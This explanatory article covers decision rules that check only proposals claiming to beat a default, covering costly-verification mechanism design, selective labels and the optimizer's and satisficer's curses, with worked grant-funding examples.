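# Checking only the claims that beat a default, and the cost of rejections nobody checks

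## How the rule works and what it leaves unrecorded

Checking only the claims that beat a default is a decision rule for people who have to judge other people's proposals but can investigate only a few of them. The default is whatever will happen if nobody makes a strong enough case for something else. Anyone with a proposal states how much better than the default it would be. The decision-maker rejects claims below a certain bar without checking them and investigates only claims above it. Economists in mechanism design (the study of rules for people who hold private information and have interests of their own) have proved that, under some fairly strict assumptions, no other rule does better. Most doubts about the rule come from statistics and learning theory, and they start from the fact that nobody ever finds out how good the proposals below the bar were.

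### A funder and its applicants

Suppose a foundation pays for a reading programme in primary schools. Every year other organisations ask for the money, each saying that its programme would teach more children to read. The foundation is the overseer (economists usually say "principal"). It decides who gets the money and pays for any investigation. Each applicant is a proposer ("agent" in economics). It knows things about its programme that the foundation doesn't, and it wants the grant whether or not that is the best use of the money. The default is the current reading programme. An applicant's claim is the improvement over the default that it reports, and its true gain is the improvement its programme would really bring, which can be negative. The bar is the level a claim has to exceed before the foundation investigates it.

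A check is that closer look, such as a site visit, an audit of past results, or a few weeks of an outside evaluator's time. Every check takes time or money; otherwise the foundation would check everybody. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives a similar example, in which several researchers compete for an agency's one grant and know far more than the agency does about their chances of a breakthrough.

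GiveWell (2026), a research organisation that directs donors' money to health and poverty programmes, comes fairly close to this in practice. Its benchmark for every programme is the good the same money would do if given as cash to people living in poverty in low-income countries. As of May 2026, its bar for funding was six times that benchmark. A guide for applicants, written when the bar was ten times cash transfers, describes a first look of one or two conversations. GiveWell's leadership then either gives the proposal low priority or approves a deeper investigation, which typically involves two to six months of calls and documents, plus a detailed cost-effectiveness model.

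GiveWell doesn't fit the rule perfectly. Its staff make the estimates themselves from what the applicant supplies, so some of the error in the "claim" is the overseer's own. They also weigh other things, such as an organisation's track record. And the bar moves with the money available, so a new applicant in effect has to beat the next grant in the queue, not cash transfers.

### What the overseer gets to see

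As a made-up example, suppose that the true gains of all the proposals follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean (average) of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average proposal is then exactly as good as the default, and half of the proposals are worse. The standard deviation measures how far values usually lie from the mean; in a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it. For the foundation, one unit of gain might stand for a hundred more children who learn to read each year.

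Applicants don't know their true gains exactly. Each claim is the true gain plus an error, and the error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the true gain:

claim = true gain + error

The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the claims have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. A claim has to lie about 0.71 of these standard deviations above the mean to clear the bar of 1, and roughly 24% of claims do.

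Suppose also that checks are exact, so that a foundation that pays for one learns the true gain. It then adopts the proposal if the true gain is above zero, since it has already paid for the check and any improvement is worth having. To keep things simple, it takes each proposal separately, as if each one concerned a different school district with its own copy of the default. Out of 1,000 proposals, this is what happens on average:

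| Outcome | Proposals | What the overseer knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim below the bar, no check | 760 | The claim |
| Checked and adopted | 211 | The claim and the true gain |
| Checked and refused | 29 | The claim and the true gain |

Two applicants show what the first row can leave out. One has a programme with a true gain of 0.6, overestimates it by 0.7 and claims 1.3. The foundation checks, finds 0.6 and adopts the programme. The other has a programme with a true gain of 1.4, underestimates it by 0.6 and claims 0.8. The foundation turns it down and records only the claim of 0.8, so its files don't show that this programme would have brought more than twice the improvement of the first.

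Much of the argument over the rule concerns conditional averages. A conditional average is the mean over only the cases that meet some condition, such as the average true gain of proposals whose claims exceed 1. The foundation can calculate this average from its checks. Proposals whose claims fall below 1 also have a definite average true gain, but the foundation cannot calculate it because it has no observations of them.

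Statisticians say that data have selective labels when the outcome was recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and explains it with a job he had as a graduate student. A company wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its decisions on very small loans, and it had repayment data for the loans its officers had approved. If the software rejected one of those loans, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had defaulted. He couldn't do this for loans that the software approved but the officers had rejected, because those loans were never made.

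The foundation is in the same position with its bar. It can use its own checks to reconstruct what would have happened with a bar of 1.5. For a bar of 0.5 it would have to extrapolate, most likely by assuming that the pattern above 1 continues below it. So the foundation can learn from the evidence it routinely collects that its bar is too low much more easily than that it is too high. It does have one advantage over the lender, who finds out about bad borrowers only by lending to them. The foundation checks before it commits, so finding each of the 29 failures in the third row costs it a check rather than a failed programme.

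Learning theorists study a repeated version of the problem called "apple tasting", which goes back to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describe a learner that meets a sequence of apples, some of them rotten, and has to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner gets no feedback on the apples it discards. Their example is a spam filter, whose users rarely check the spam folder for legitimate mail. In the formal set-up of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner records a star in place of each rejected item's true label, so the foundation's files for an average thousand applicants would contain 760 stars.

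Real records can leave out weaker ideas entirely. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, used cash transfers as its default. Its *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* looked back at 33 of its larger grants, worth $73 million in total, whose value staff had roughly estimated beforehand. All 33 estimates were at or above the bar. Staff generally made such estimates only for grants they already leaned towards, so many weaker ideas may never have had a claim on file. Outsiders often see even less. Since 2021, GiveWell has published write-ups only of the grants it recommends, not of those it investigated and rejected.

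### Honest error and exaggeration

A claim can be wrong because the proposer was mistaken or because the proposer was lying, and the difference affects what a check can achieve. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, divide forecasting errors into honest mistakes, strategic manipulation and bad luck. As an example of honest mistakes, they cite an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and had no obvious reason to fool anyone. As an example of manipulation, they cite the Sydney Opera House, whose initial budget of seven million Australian dollars they say was chosen for political reasons, to win approval before an election. The building eventually cost 102 million.

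Honest optimism and manipulation look much the same from the outside. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors report that a study of 44 urban rail projects found average cost overruns of 45% and half the forecast number of passengers, which either could explain. They recommend countering optimism by forecasting from the results of similar past projects, and manipulation through transparency, accountability and better incentives.

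A threatened check belongs with the second group of remedies. It can stop a proposer from lying but not from being wrong. In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, every agent knows its own value to the principal, so a false claim can only be a lie. A check reveals whatever the agent knew, and an agent whose claim fails the check doesn't get the good. The researchers allow for bad luck by reading the agent's "value" as its best estimate given what it knows, so a claim that passes the check can still disappoint later. In the foundation's numbers, by contrast, nobody lies, every applicant is somewhat mistaken, and a check uncovers more than the applicant knew, so a result proved for the model needn't hold there.

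Suppose now that all the applicants exaggerate by adding 1 to what they honestly believe. Half of the claims would then clear the bar instead of 24%, and a foundation with a budget for 240 checks would face 500. If the foundation knew about the exaggeration, it could raise the bar to 2, and the same 240 claims would clear it as before. Exaggeration that varies between applicants is much harder to undo, because no single shift of the bar corrects for it.

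The numbers also make real proposers look better than they are, because the errors in them average out to zero. Open Philanthropy suspected that its own estimates were too high even when staff weren't trying to get a grant over the bar, partly because staff already liked the grants they were judging. Unintentional errors like this raise claims just as exaggeration does.

### Where the idea comes from

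The formal study of costly checking began with Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. He wanted to explain why firms so often borrow with plain debt, which requires a fixed payment however well the business does, and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. In his model, one party, here a firm, has an uncertain income that only it can see unless somebody pays for verification, which is always exact. The best contract for sharing the risk has the firm pay a fixed amount without verification unless it reports that it did badly. Its income is then verified, which Townsend interprets as bankruptcy, and it pays less.

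Townsend's firm gains by reporting bad news, so its low reports are checked. The foundation checks high reports instead, because grant applicants gain by reporting good news. Both rules leave a range of outcomes unverified. Similarly, an insurer doesn't hear about customers' losses below the deductible, because nobody files a claim for them.

Townsend also found a weakness in his own scheme. Checking every low report deters lying more strongly than necessary, so the parties can often check only some of them at random, save part of the cost and still get honest reports. He thought this was a major criticism of contracts with fixed rules for when to verify, and noted that tax authorities and bank examiners choose some of their audits at random.

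Townsend's contracts rely on payments between the parties. Later economists asked what an overseer can do when money can't change hands, as with most grants and public decisions. Ben-Porath and colleagues showed that the overseer should give the good to one pre-chosen agent without checking, unless another agent's claim exceeds a threshold. Their result also covers an overseer who keeps the good by default. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, studied the choice between a new policy and the status quo when several people hold relevant information. In their best rule, the overseer verifies a specific claim only if it is decisive, meaning it changes the decision. People who favour the policy but have a weaker case vote for it without giving a figure, so the overseer learns neither the true value of a weak case nor the value its supporter would have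 claimed.

The case for the rule is that checking every claim above the bar removes the reward for lying, while a claim that beats the default by less than the cost of a check isn't worth checking even if it is true. One objection is that claims that clear the bar tend to have benefited from chance errors, so an overseer who takes them at face value overrates them. Another is that some of the unchecked rejections were better than the default, and the overseer can't tell how many. A third is that an overseer who judges proposers by their checked claims learns from an unrepresentative sample, in which cautious proposers who rarely clear the bar hardly appear.

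## The case for checking only claims that beat the default

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no procedure gives the overseer a higher expected payoff than this rule, even if it allows several rounds of talks and checks. An overseer that follows the rule will sometimes turn down the better proposal, but any way of avoiding that would lose the overseer more than it gained.

### The model

The overseer has one good to give away, such as a grant, and several proposers want it. Each proposer knows its own value to the overseer, t. The overseer doesn't know t, but for any number x it knows the probability F(x) that a proposer's value is x or less. The values of different proposers are independent. The overseer can check a proposer at cost c and learn its t exactly. No money changes hands. A proposer cares only about its chance of getting the good, and a check costs it nothing. The overseer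 announces its rule in advance and sticks to it. It tries to maximise the value it gets from the good minus what it spends on checks.

The default is usually one of the proposers, so its value is also uncertain. Claims here are therefore total values, not gains over the default.

Suppose the foundation has to choose between the current reading programme and a single challenger. Each programme's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so F(x) = x and the average is 0.5. A check costs 0.08. If the foundation could see both values for free, it would choose the better programme and get 2/3 on average. If it could never check, both programmes would claim to be worth 1, and it would get 0.5 on average whichever it chose.

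### Building the rule step by step

Ben-Porath and colleagues explain their result by starting from a simple rule and improving it. The rule is to always check the highest claim and hand over the good if that claim is true. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie helps only if it becomes the highest claim, and then the overseer catches it. The better programme always wins, but the foundation pays for a check every time.

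When the highest claim is below 0.08, the check costs more than the programme could be worth, so the foundation does better to skip the check and give the grant to nobody. Proposers still have no reason to lie, since a claim inflated above 0.08 would trigger a check. But every programme has some value, so the foundation can do slightly better still by giving the grant to one of the two proposers at random.

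The foundation gains more by choosing the same programme every time both claims are low. Suppose it always picks the current one. Whenever the challenger claims less than 0.08, the current programme now gets the grant whatever its own claim. It has nothing to gain from lying in these cases, so the foundation can stop checking it, even when it claims to be worth 0.9. The grant goes to the same programme as before, and the foundation saves a check.

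This is already a favoured-agent mechanism, with the current programme as the favoured proposer and a bar of 0.08 for the challenger. The only remaining step is to choose the best bar, which is 0.4 for these numbers. The table shows the foundation's average payoff, net of checks, at each step.

| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never check | 0.5000 |
| Always check the highest claim | 0.5867 |
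| Skip the check if both claims are below 0.08, and give the grant to nobody | 0.5868 |
| Skip the check if both claims are below 0.08, and choose at random | 0.5871 |
| Favour the current programme, with a bar of 0.08 for the challenger | 0.5930 |
| Favour the current programme, with a bar of 0.4 for the challenger | 0.6080 |
| Ideal: both values known for free | 0.6667 |

Almost all of the improvement over constant checking comes from having a favoured proposer and raising the threshold. Skipping checks that could never be worthwhile adds very little.

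The general rule covers any number of proposers, whose checking costs may differ. The overseer subtracts the cost of checking each claim from the claim to get a net claim. If every challenger's net claim is below a threshold, the overseer gives the good to the favoured proposer without checking anyone. If at least one challenger's net claim is above it, the overseer checks the proposer with the highest net claim, who may be the favoured one, and hands over the good if the claim is true.

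### Why no other rule does better

No procedure can beat the last one above. The steps so far don't prove this, as Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, but their main theorem does. It states that a mechanism is optimal if and only if it is essentially a randomisation over optimal favoured-agent mechanisms. The randomisation only matters when several such mechanisms tie for best. In the example, the two programmes look identical to the foundation beforehand, so it could just as well favour the challenger or toss a coin. "Essentially" means that two mechanisms count as the same if they give every proposer the same chance of a check and the same chance of receiving the good at each value, ignoring events of probability zero.

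The proof rests on an unusual feature of the problem. In most models of this kind, what a proposer gains from a lie depends on the truth. Here a false claim of 0.9 succeeds if the overseer doesn't check it and fails if it does, whether the truth is 0.1 or 0.6. The most tempted liars are therefore the ones whose honest claims give them the worst chance of winning. Write φ for a proposer's worst chance. The overseer has to check each claim just often enough that a false version of it would succeed with probability φ and no more:

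probability of a check = probability of getting the good − φ

Putting this into the overseer's payoff gives

expected payoff = E Σ [p(t − c) + φc]

where E stands for the average over all possible values, Σ adds up over the proposers, and p is a proposer's chance of getting the good. It is as if the overseer paid for a check on every winner and then got back φc for each proposer to whom it had guaranteed a minimum chance. A guarantee saves checks, but it also means that the good sometimes goes to a poor proposal.

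For any given threshold, the payoff is linear in these guarantees and the possible combinations of guarantees form a convex set, so one of the set's corners is always a best choice. When every proposal is worth something to the overseer, the best corner gives one proposer, the default, the largest possible guarantee and the others none. In the example, the current programme has a guaranteed chance of 0.4, because that is how often the challenger falls below the bar, and the refund is 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032.

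Under this rule, a proposer never loses by being honest, so it doesn't have to guess what the others are like or what they will claim. A challenger whose true value is below the bar gets nothing if it tells the truth, and nothing if it inflates its claim enough to win, because the check exposes it. Its incentive to be honest is therefore weak, since it has nothing to lose by lying either. A challenger above the bar wins with an honest claim if its net claim is the highest. Exaggerating can only get it checked, and it would then fail the check. The favoured proposer gets the good regardless of its own claim when all the challengers are below the bar; otherwise the overseer treats it like everybody else.

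The overseer doesn't need extra checks to make honesty best in every case rather than only on average. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) showed in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that for any rule under which honesty is best on average, there is an equivalent rule under which it is best in every case. At every value, each proposer keeps the same chance of being checked and the same chance of getting the good, though the overseer may have to change who wins in which cases. In one of their examples, making honesty best in every case without changing the allocation raises the probability of a check by 0.1 at every value, while changing the allocation achieves it with no additional checks.

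### Where to put the bar

Suppose that the best challenger has a net claim of v. The overseer can give the good to the favoured proposer unchecked, which is worth E(t) on average. Or it can ask the favoured proposer for a claim too and check whichever of the two is higher, which is worth E max(t − c, v). The threshold is the v at which the two options are equally good. If t* stands for v + c, this condition becomes

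E(t) = E max(t, t*) − c

A higher threshold than this would change the outcome only when the best challenger fell between the two thresholds, and the overseer would then get E(t) when it could have had more. With a lower threshold, the overseer would run checks when E(t) was the better option.

Moving E(t) to the other side gives a form that is easier to interpret. The difference between max(t, t*) and t is t* − t when the favoured proposer is worth less than t*, and zero otherwise. Its average has to equal c, and this average is also the area under F up to t*:

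∫ F(τ) dτ = c, with the integral running from the lowest possible value to t*

If all checks cost the same, the left-hand side is the average improvement from replacing the favoured proposer with a challenger worth t* whenever that challenger is better. The bar is set where this average improvement equals the cost of a check.

In the foundation's case F(τ) = τ, so the integral is t*²/2. Setting it equal to the checking cost of 0.08 gives t* = 0.4, and subtracting that cost gives a threshold of 0.32. This satisfies the first equation, since E max(t, 0.4) is 0.58, and subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.5, the average value of the current programme. If the checking cost were 0.02, t* would fall to 0.2. If it were 0.32, t* would rise to 0.8, and if it were 0.5 or more, no challenger could exceed t*.

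Only the part of F below t* enters the formula. The chance that the current programme is extremely good doesn't affect the bar, because such a programme would win the comparison anyway.

The overseer should favour the proposer with the highest t* − c. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that, other things being equal, this favours proposers who are expensive to check, who tend to have high values, or whose values are less uncertain, so that the overseer would learn less from checking them. This fits how organisations often use an experienced unit or an established supplier as their default. But the researchers point out that because proposers benefit from being favoured, they all have a reason to make themselves harder to check, which makes the overseer worse off. They add that the other proposers may suspect favouritism, so an overseer might prefer a rule that treats everyone alike even if it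 costs more.

The favoured proposer may rarely win. In one of their examples, the favoured proposer is worth 1 on average and is very expensive to check, while its rival is worth anything between 0.99 and 1.99 and is almost free to check. The rival exceeds the threshold of 1 nearly every time, so the favoured proposer gets the good only slightly more than 1% of the time.

### When the overseer knows what the default is worth

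The default is often something the overseer already has, such as the option of keeping the money for later, rather than a rival proposal. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat this option as one more agent, whose value R is known and costs nothing to check. If R is high enough, the overseer favours this agent and sets the threshold at R. A proposal then has to claim more than R + c, where c is the cost of a check.

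Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider the case of a single proposer. If t* − c is at least R, the overseer hands over the good without a check. Otherwise, it checks any claim of R + c or more and keeps the good if the claim is lower. With a uniform distribution and a checking cost of c = 0.08, the overseer starts checking when R exceeds 0.32.

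Suppose R is 0.4. The bar is then 0.48, and the overseer's average payoff is 0.535, compared with 0.5 if it always gave the good away unchecked and 0.4 if it always kept it. So the overseer should keep the good by default, even though the average proposal is better than the default, because the threat of a check lets it pick out the proposals that are much better. Chen and colleagues work through an example with two such proposers, in which the overseer keeps the good with probability 0.48², or about 0.23.

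With one proposer, the missed improvements are the proposals worth between 0.4 and 0.48. They turn up 8% of the time, and each would have brought a gain of less than 0.08, which is less than the cost of a check. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 0.0032. The argument for the rule is clearest when the overseer knows what the default is worth and proposers are truthful and well informed, because the overseer then never rejects a proposal that would have been worth checking. When the default's value is uncertain, as with the two reading programmes, the overseer can miss a bigger improvement.

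### A new policy against the status quo

Erlanson and Kleiner consider a new policy about which several people hold information. They represent each person's information as a number, positive if it supports the policy and negative if it counts against it. Ideally, the overseer would adopt the policy whenever these numbers add up to more than zero. But supporters and opponents will both exaggerate if they can do so without consequences.

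Under the best rule in this model, people with weak cases vote yes or no, and each vote carries a fixed weight. People with stronger cases make specific claims, which the overseer discounts by the cost of checking them, c. A supporter's claim of t counts as t − c, and an opponent's negative claim of t counts as t + c, which brings it closer to zero. The policy goes ahead if the total is positive, and the overseer checks only decisive claims.

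In an example with one supporter and one opponent, the supporter's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the opponent's anywhere between −1 and 0. Checking the supporter costs 0.02 and checking the opponent costs 0.08. The fixed weights come from the same kind of equation as the bar above, with a bare yes counting as 0.18 and a bare no as −0.32. If neither person makes a claim, the total is −0.14, so the status quo stays.

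If the supporter claims 0.7, it counts as 0.68. The total is 0.36, and the policy goes ahead once the overseer has checked the claim. If the supporter claims 0.3, it counts as 0.28 and the total is −0.04, so the status quo stays and the overseer checks nothing. But if the opponent who voted no had only a very weak case, say −0.05, the policy was actually worth 0.25.

Erlanson and Kleiner explain why the overseer should accept such errors. Without checks, everyone would exaggerate, and the rule already uses the fewest checks that keep people honest. The rule subtracts the cost of checking from each claim because the overseer has to check any claim that changes the decision.

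The overseer gives all weak supporters the same weight because distinguishing among them would require more checks on strong claims. Suppose only the very weakest supporter had the lowest chance of getting the policy adopted. To keep that person honest, the overseer would have to check every stronger claim some of the time. Giving that person a slightly better chance would hardly change the overseer's decisions, because almost nobody is exactly that weak, but it would let the overseer check all the stronger claims less often. The overseer gains by raising the lowest chance until a whole range of weak supporters share it.

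The researchers apply this to the European Commission, which reviews large mergers and weighs the efficiency gains that the companies claim. They suggest that the Commission might do well to credit every merger with a predetermined gain, even without supporting documents, and to discount claims that are expensive to verify. They also advise it to work out which claims could change its decision before it verifies any. This last step depends on exact checks, because an overseer whose checks sometimes miss a lie also has to check some claims that aren't decisive.

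### When the overseer knows less or has few checks

A real overseer rarely knows F. A foundation that funds a few programmes a year, for example, can't say precisely how likely each value is. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes the overseer has only rough information about the values and maximises its expected payoff under the worst distribution consistent with that information. Many rules tie for best by this standard, including some that waste checks whenever things turn out better than the worst case. So the paper also requires that no other rule do at least as well as the chosen one under every possible distribution and better under at least one. Some favoured-agent mechanism always meets both requirements.

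The favoured proposer and the threshold depend on what the overseer knows. If it knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each proposer, it favours the one with the highest minimum and uses that minimum as the threshold. If it also has a lower limit for each proposer's average value, it favours the one with the highest limit and uses that proposer's highest possible value as the threshold. If it also knows that the values are independent, it favours the same proposer but uses the lower limit of that proposer's average as the threshold.

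The next table applies these rules to the two reading programmes. The last column shows what the foundation would get on average if the values were uniform and independent.

| What the foundation knows | Threshold | Claim the challenger must exceed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.608 |
| Only that values lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.593 |
| Also that the averages are at least 0.5 | 1 | Impossible | 0.500 |
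| Also that the values are independent | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.601 |

Once the foundation learns something about the averages, it stops checking altogether. It now has a safe option, because the current programme is worth at least 0.5 on average. It also fears that strong challengers might appear only when the current programme is strong as well, in which case it would pay for a check and gain little from switching. If the challengers' strength is independent of the current programme's, this can't happen, and checking becomes worthwhile again.

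Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that an overseer that knows only each proposer's average should give the good to the proposer with the highest average and check nobody. In their single-proposer case with R = 0.4, this overseer gives the good away unchecked and gets 0.5 instead of 0.535.

These results support the form of the rule more than any particular threshold. Favouring one proposer remains a good policy under all three kinds of ignorance, but the right threshold for the same two programmes ranges from 0.08 to one too high for any proposer to meet. The thresholds also no longer depend on the cost of a check, although a challenger's claim still has to exceed the threshold by that cost. The models still assume that proposers know their own values exactly, so setting a threshold for proposers who are honest but mistaken is a different problem.

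The rule changes more when the overseer has a fixed number of checks. In Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, the overseer has several identical goods, such as work permits for skilled immigrants, and can check fewer applicants than there are goods. Checks are free up to that number. The best rule has two cutoffs. Suppose there are 100 permits and 40 checks. Applicants above the upper cutoff get a permit if they are among the top 100, and applicants between the cutoffs get one if they are among the top 40. The overseer checks 40 of these winners at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and gives out the remaining permits by lottery.

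The lottery gives weak applicants a reason to be honest. They have a fair chance of a permit without lying, and a lie might lead to a check that disqualifies them. But honesty is no longer always the best choice. A weak applicant who somehow knew that more than 100 others were above the upper cutoff would do better to lie, because no permits would be left for the lottery.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) studies proposers who arrive over time and wait in a queue. The optimal rule again has a cutoff. Only the highest claim in the queue can win, and the overseer checks only when it is about to hand over the good. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) adds a limit on the number of checks, so the overseer must also decide how many to save for later arrivals.

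### The better proposals that the overseer turns away

These economists all recognised that an improvement can be missed. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare their rule with an ideal in which the overseer knows every value without checking. With two proposers, they find exactly three ways the rule can fall short. The favoured proposer may get the good even though the challenger is better. The overseer may have to incur the cost of a check. Comparing net claims can also pick the wrong winner if one proposer costs more to check than the other.

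Checking either reading programme costs the same, so the foundation never suffers the third kind of loss. On average, it falls about 0.059 short of the ideal (0.667 − 0.608). Of this, 0.048 is the cost of checks, which the foundation pays whenever the challenger's claim exceeds 0.4. The other 0.011 comes from passing over better challengers.

A challenger is passed over when it is worth less than 0.4 but more than the current programme, which happens with probability 0.4²/2 = 0.08. (The match with the cost of a check is a quirk of the uniform distribution.) The challenger would then have been better by 0.133 on average, and by almost 0.4 in an extreme case. In hindsight, many of these rejections look like mistakes, because the gain would have exceeded the 0.08 cost of a check.

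But the foundation can't pick out those cases beforehand. It could ask the challenger for its value and act on low claims too, but if a claim of 0.3 could win the grant unchecked, a challenger worth 0.1 would claim 0.3. To keep challengers honest, the foundation would have to go back to checking the highest claim every time. That would add a check in the 40% of cases where the challenger is below the bar, at an average cost of 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. In return, the foundation would recover the average loss of 0.0107 from passed-over challengers. The extra checks would cost three times as much as they recovered, and with a uniform distribution this ratio is the same for any checking cost up to 0.5.

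Lowering the bar part of the way wouldn't help either. The expected improvement from considering a challenger equals the cost of a check at 0.4 and is smaller for weaker challengers. Checking proposers whom the overseer will refuse anyway is even less useful in these models. Someone who won't get the good has nothing to lose, so the threat of a check can't keep them honest, and the overseer already knows everything else the check could reveal.

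A good proposal that the overseer rejected is therefore not an argument against the rule on its own, because the calculation that sets the bar already includes such cases. A critic has to show that they are more common or cause larger losses than the overseer assumed. In the model neither is possible, because the overseer knows F. Before any application arrives, it can calculate that it will pass over a better challenger 8% of the time and lose 0.0107 on average. An overseer that has to estimate F from its own records can't be sure of either number.

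## The objection that winners' gains are overstated

The simplest way for an overseer to estimate how much good the winners do is to average their claims. This estimate will be too high, even if every proposer is honest and the errors across all proposers average zero. In the foundation's example, the applicants who clear the bar of 1 have an average claimed gain of 1.83, but their programmes deliver an average of 0.92.

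### How a bar inflates honest claims

Among programmes with a true gain of 0.6, applicants' errors average out, so their claims also average 0.6. But an applicant in this group has to overestimate by more than 0.4 to clear the bar. About a third do, and their claims average 1.67. The applicants whose underestimates would have balanced these overestimates are all rejected.

Better programmes need less luck, so their winning claims are closer to the truth:

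| True gain | Chance of clearing the bar | Average claim when it does | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 1.4 | 66% | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.06 | 0.06 |

A programme that is no better than the default sometimes passes the threshold too, and when it does, it looks almost as good as one with a true gain of 0.6.

To get the average for all winners, we need the mean of the part of a bell curve that lies above a cutoff. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the mean, and the mean is zero, the formula is

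average above the cutoff = standard deviation × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the area beyond it. The claims have a standard deviation of 1.414, so the bar of 1 is at z = 0.707. The height there is 0.311 and the area is 0.240, which gives an average winning claim of 1.83. True gains and errors vary equally in this example, so on average half of any claim is true gain and half is error. Half of 1.83 is 0.92.

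Most winners' gains are also overestimated. The true gain and the error have the same distribution, so they are interchangeable in this calculation. Of the 240 winners, 211 have a positive true gain, so 211 must also have a positive error, and only the other 29 are better than claimed.

### From the optimizer's curse to the satisficer's curse

Keith Brown described the effect in company investments in 1974, in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects*. The bias is only "apparent" because a company that funds the projects with the best forecasts should expect those projects to earn less than forecast, even if its forecasters have no tendency to be optimistic.

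The effect's best-known name comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment because the option is worth zero. The average is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten.

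The options don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value can't be higher than the best option's. Its estimate minus its value is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the average overstatement can't be negative.

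Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* also defines the "value added" by an analysis as the estimated value of the option it recommends minus the estimated value of the default, the option the decision-maker would have chosen without any analysis. Nobody picked the default for its high estimate, so that estimate should be right on average. The recommended option's estimate is too high, and subtracting the default's estimate doesn't remove any of the excess, so a consultant who reports value added will overstate it by the full amount of the curse.

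Smith and Winkler at first underestimated how much disappointment remains when options differ in quality, and they published a correction (2007) after a reader alerted them to an error in their simulation. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it is 0.21, not 0.05. In that second case the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, so even somebody who nearly always chooses correctly should expect to get less than the estimate. Ben-Haim's notes, written 12 years after the correction, still reproduce the original numbers.

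The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, which affects bidders in auctions, both involve a comparison between several options or bids. The satisficer's curse requires only a threshold. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, defined it as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when somebody chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, and described it as the most general of the three. A "satisficer" accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best. A foundation that received one application a year would still overrate the ones that exceeded its threshold. If it received several and picked the highest claim, as in the favoured-agent mechanism, the competition would add to the overstatement.

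### What a check can fix

A foundation whose checks are exact can avoid the problem by using the results. It checks all 240 winners, finds that their true gains average 0.92, and turns down the 29 that are worse than the default. The other 211 claimed an average gain of 1.88 and will deliver 1.09. The foundation has both figures, so its accounts will be wrong only if it adds up the claimed gains instead of the checked ones.

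Noisy checks also give an unbiased average if their errors are independent of the applicants' errors. Suppose that each check result is the true gain plus such an error, with a standard deviation of 1, so that the checks are no more precise than the claims. The foundation decided which proposals to check before it saw any results, so the errors in the results cancel out and the 240 results average 0.92. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves more generally that anyone who chooses on the basis of one unbiased estimate and forms expectations from a second, independent one will on average get what they expect. Data scientists use the same principle when they select a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another.

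This works only if the foundation includes every winner's result in the average. If it funds only the winners whose check results also exceed 1, 113 of the 240 pass. Their check results average 1.99, but their true gains average 1.33. The check is now also used to select programmes, so those that pass tend to have been lucky in both measurements. The foundation would need a third measurement, such as an evaluation after a year of teaching, to find out what these 113 programmes achieve.

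Most overseers also have to estimate how good the default is. Suppose the foundation's estimate for the current programme in each school district has an independent error, again with a standard deviation of 1, and applicants calculate their gains from this estimate. A challenger now benefits if the applicant overrates the new programme or if the foundation underrates the old one. About 28% of claims clear the bar. Their average claimed gain is 2.08, and their average actual gain is 0.69.

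Even an exact check of the new programme won't remove the overstatement unless the foundation also measures the current programme again. If it compares the result with its old estimate of the current programme, it will find an average gain of 1.38, twice the true figure, because the errors in its old estimates helped decide who won. If instead all applicants compare themselves with one shared estimate, an error in that estimate moves every claim in the same direction, so averaging over more winners doesn't reduce it.

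Even a correct average for winners is a poor guide to proposals in general. The 1,000 proposals in the example have an average true gain of 0, compared with 0.92 for the winners. If the foundation lowered its bar or funded some applicants by lottery, it couldn't expect a gain of 0.92 from each additional programme.

### Discounting the claims

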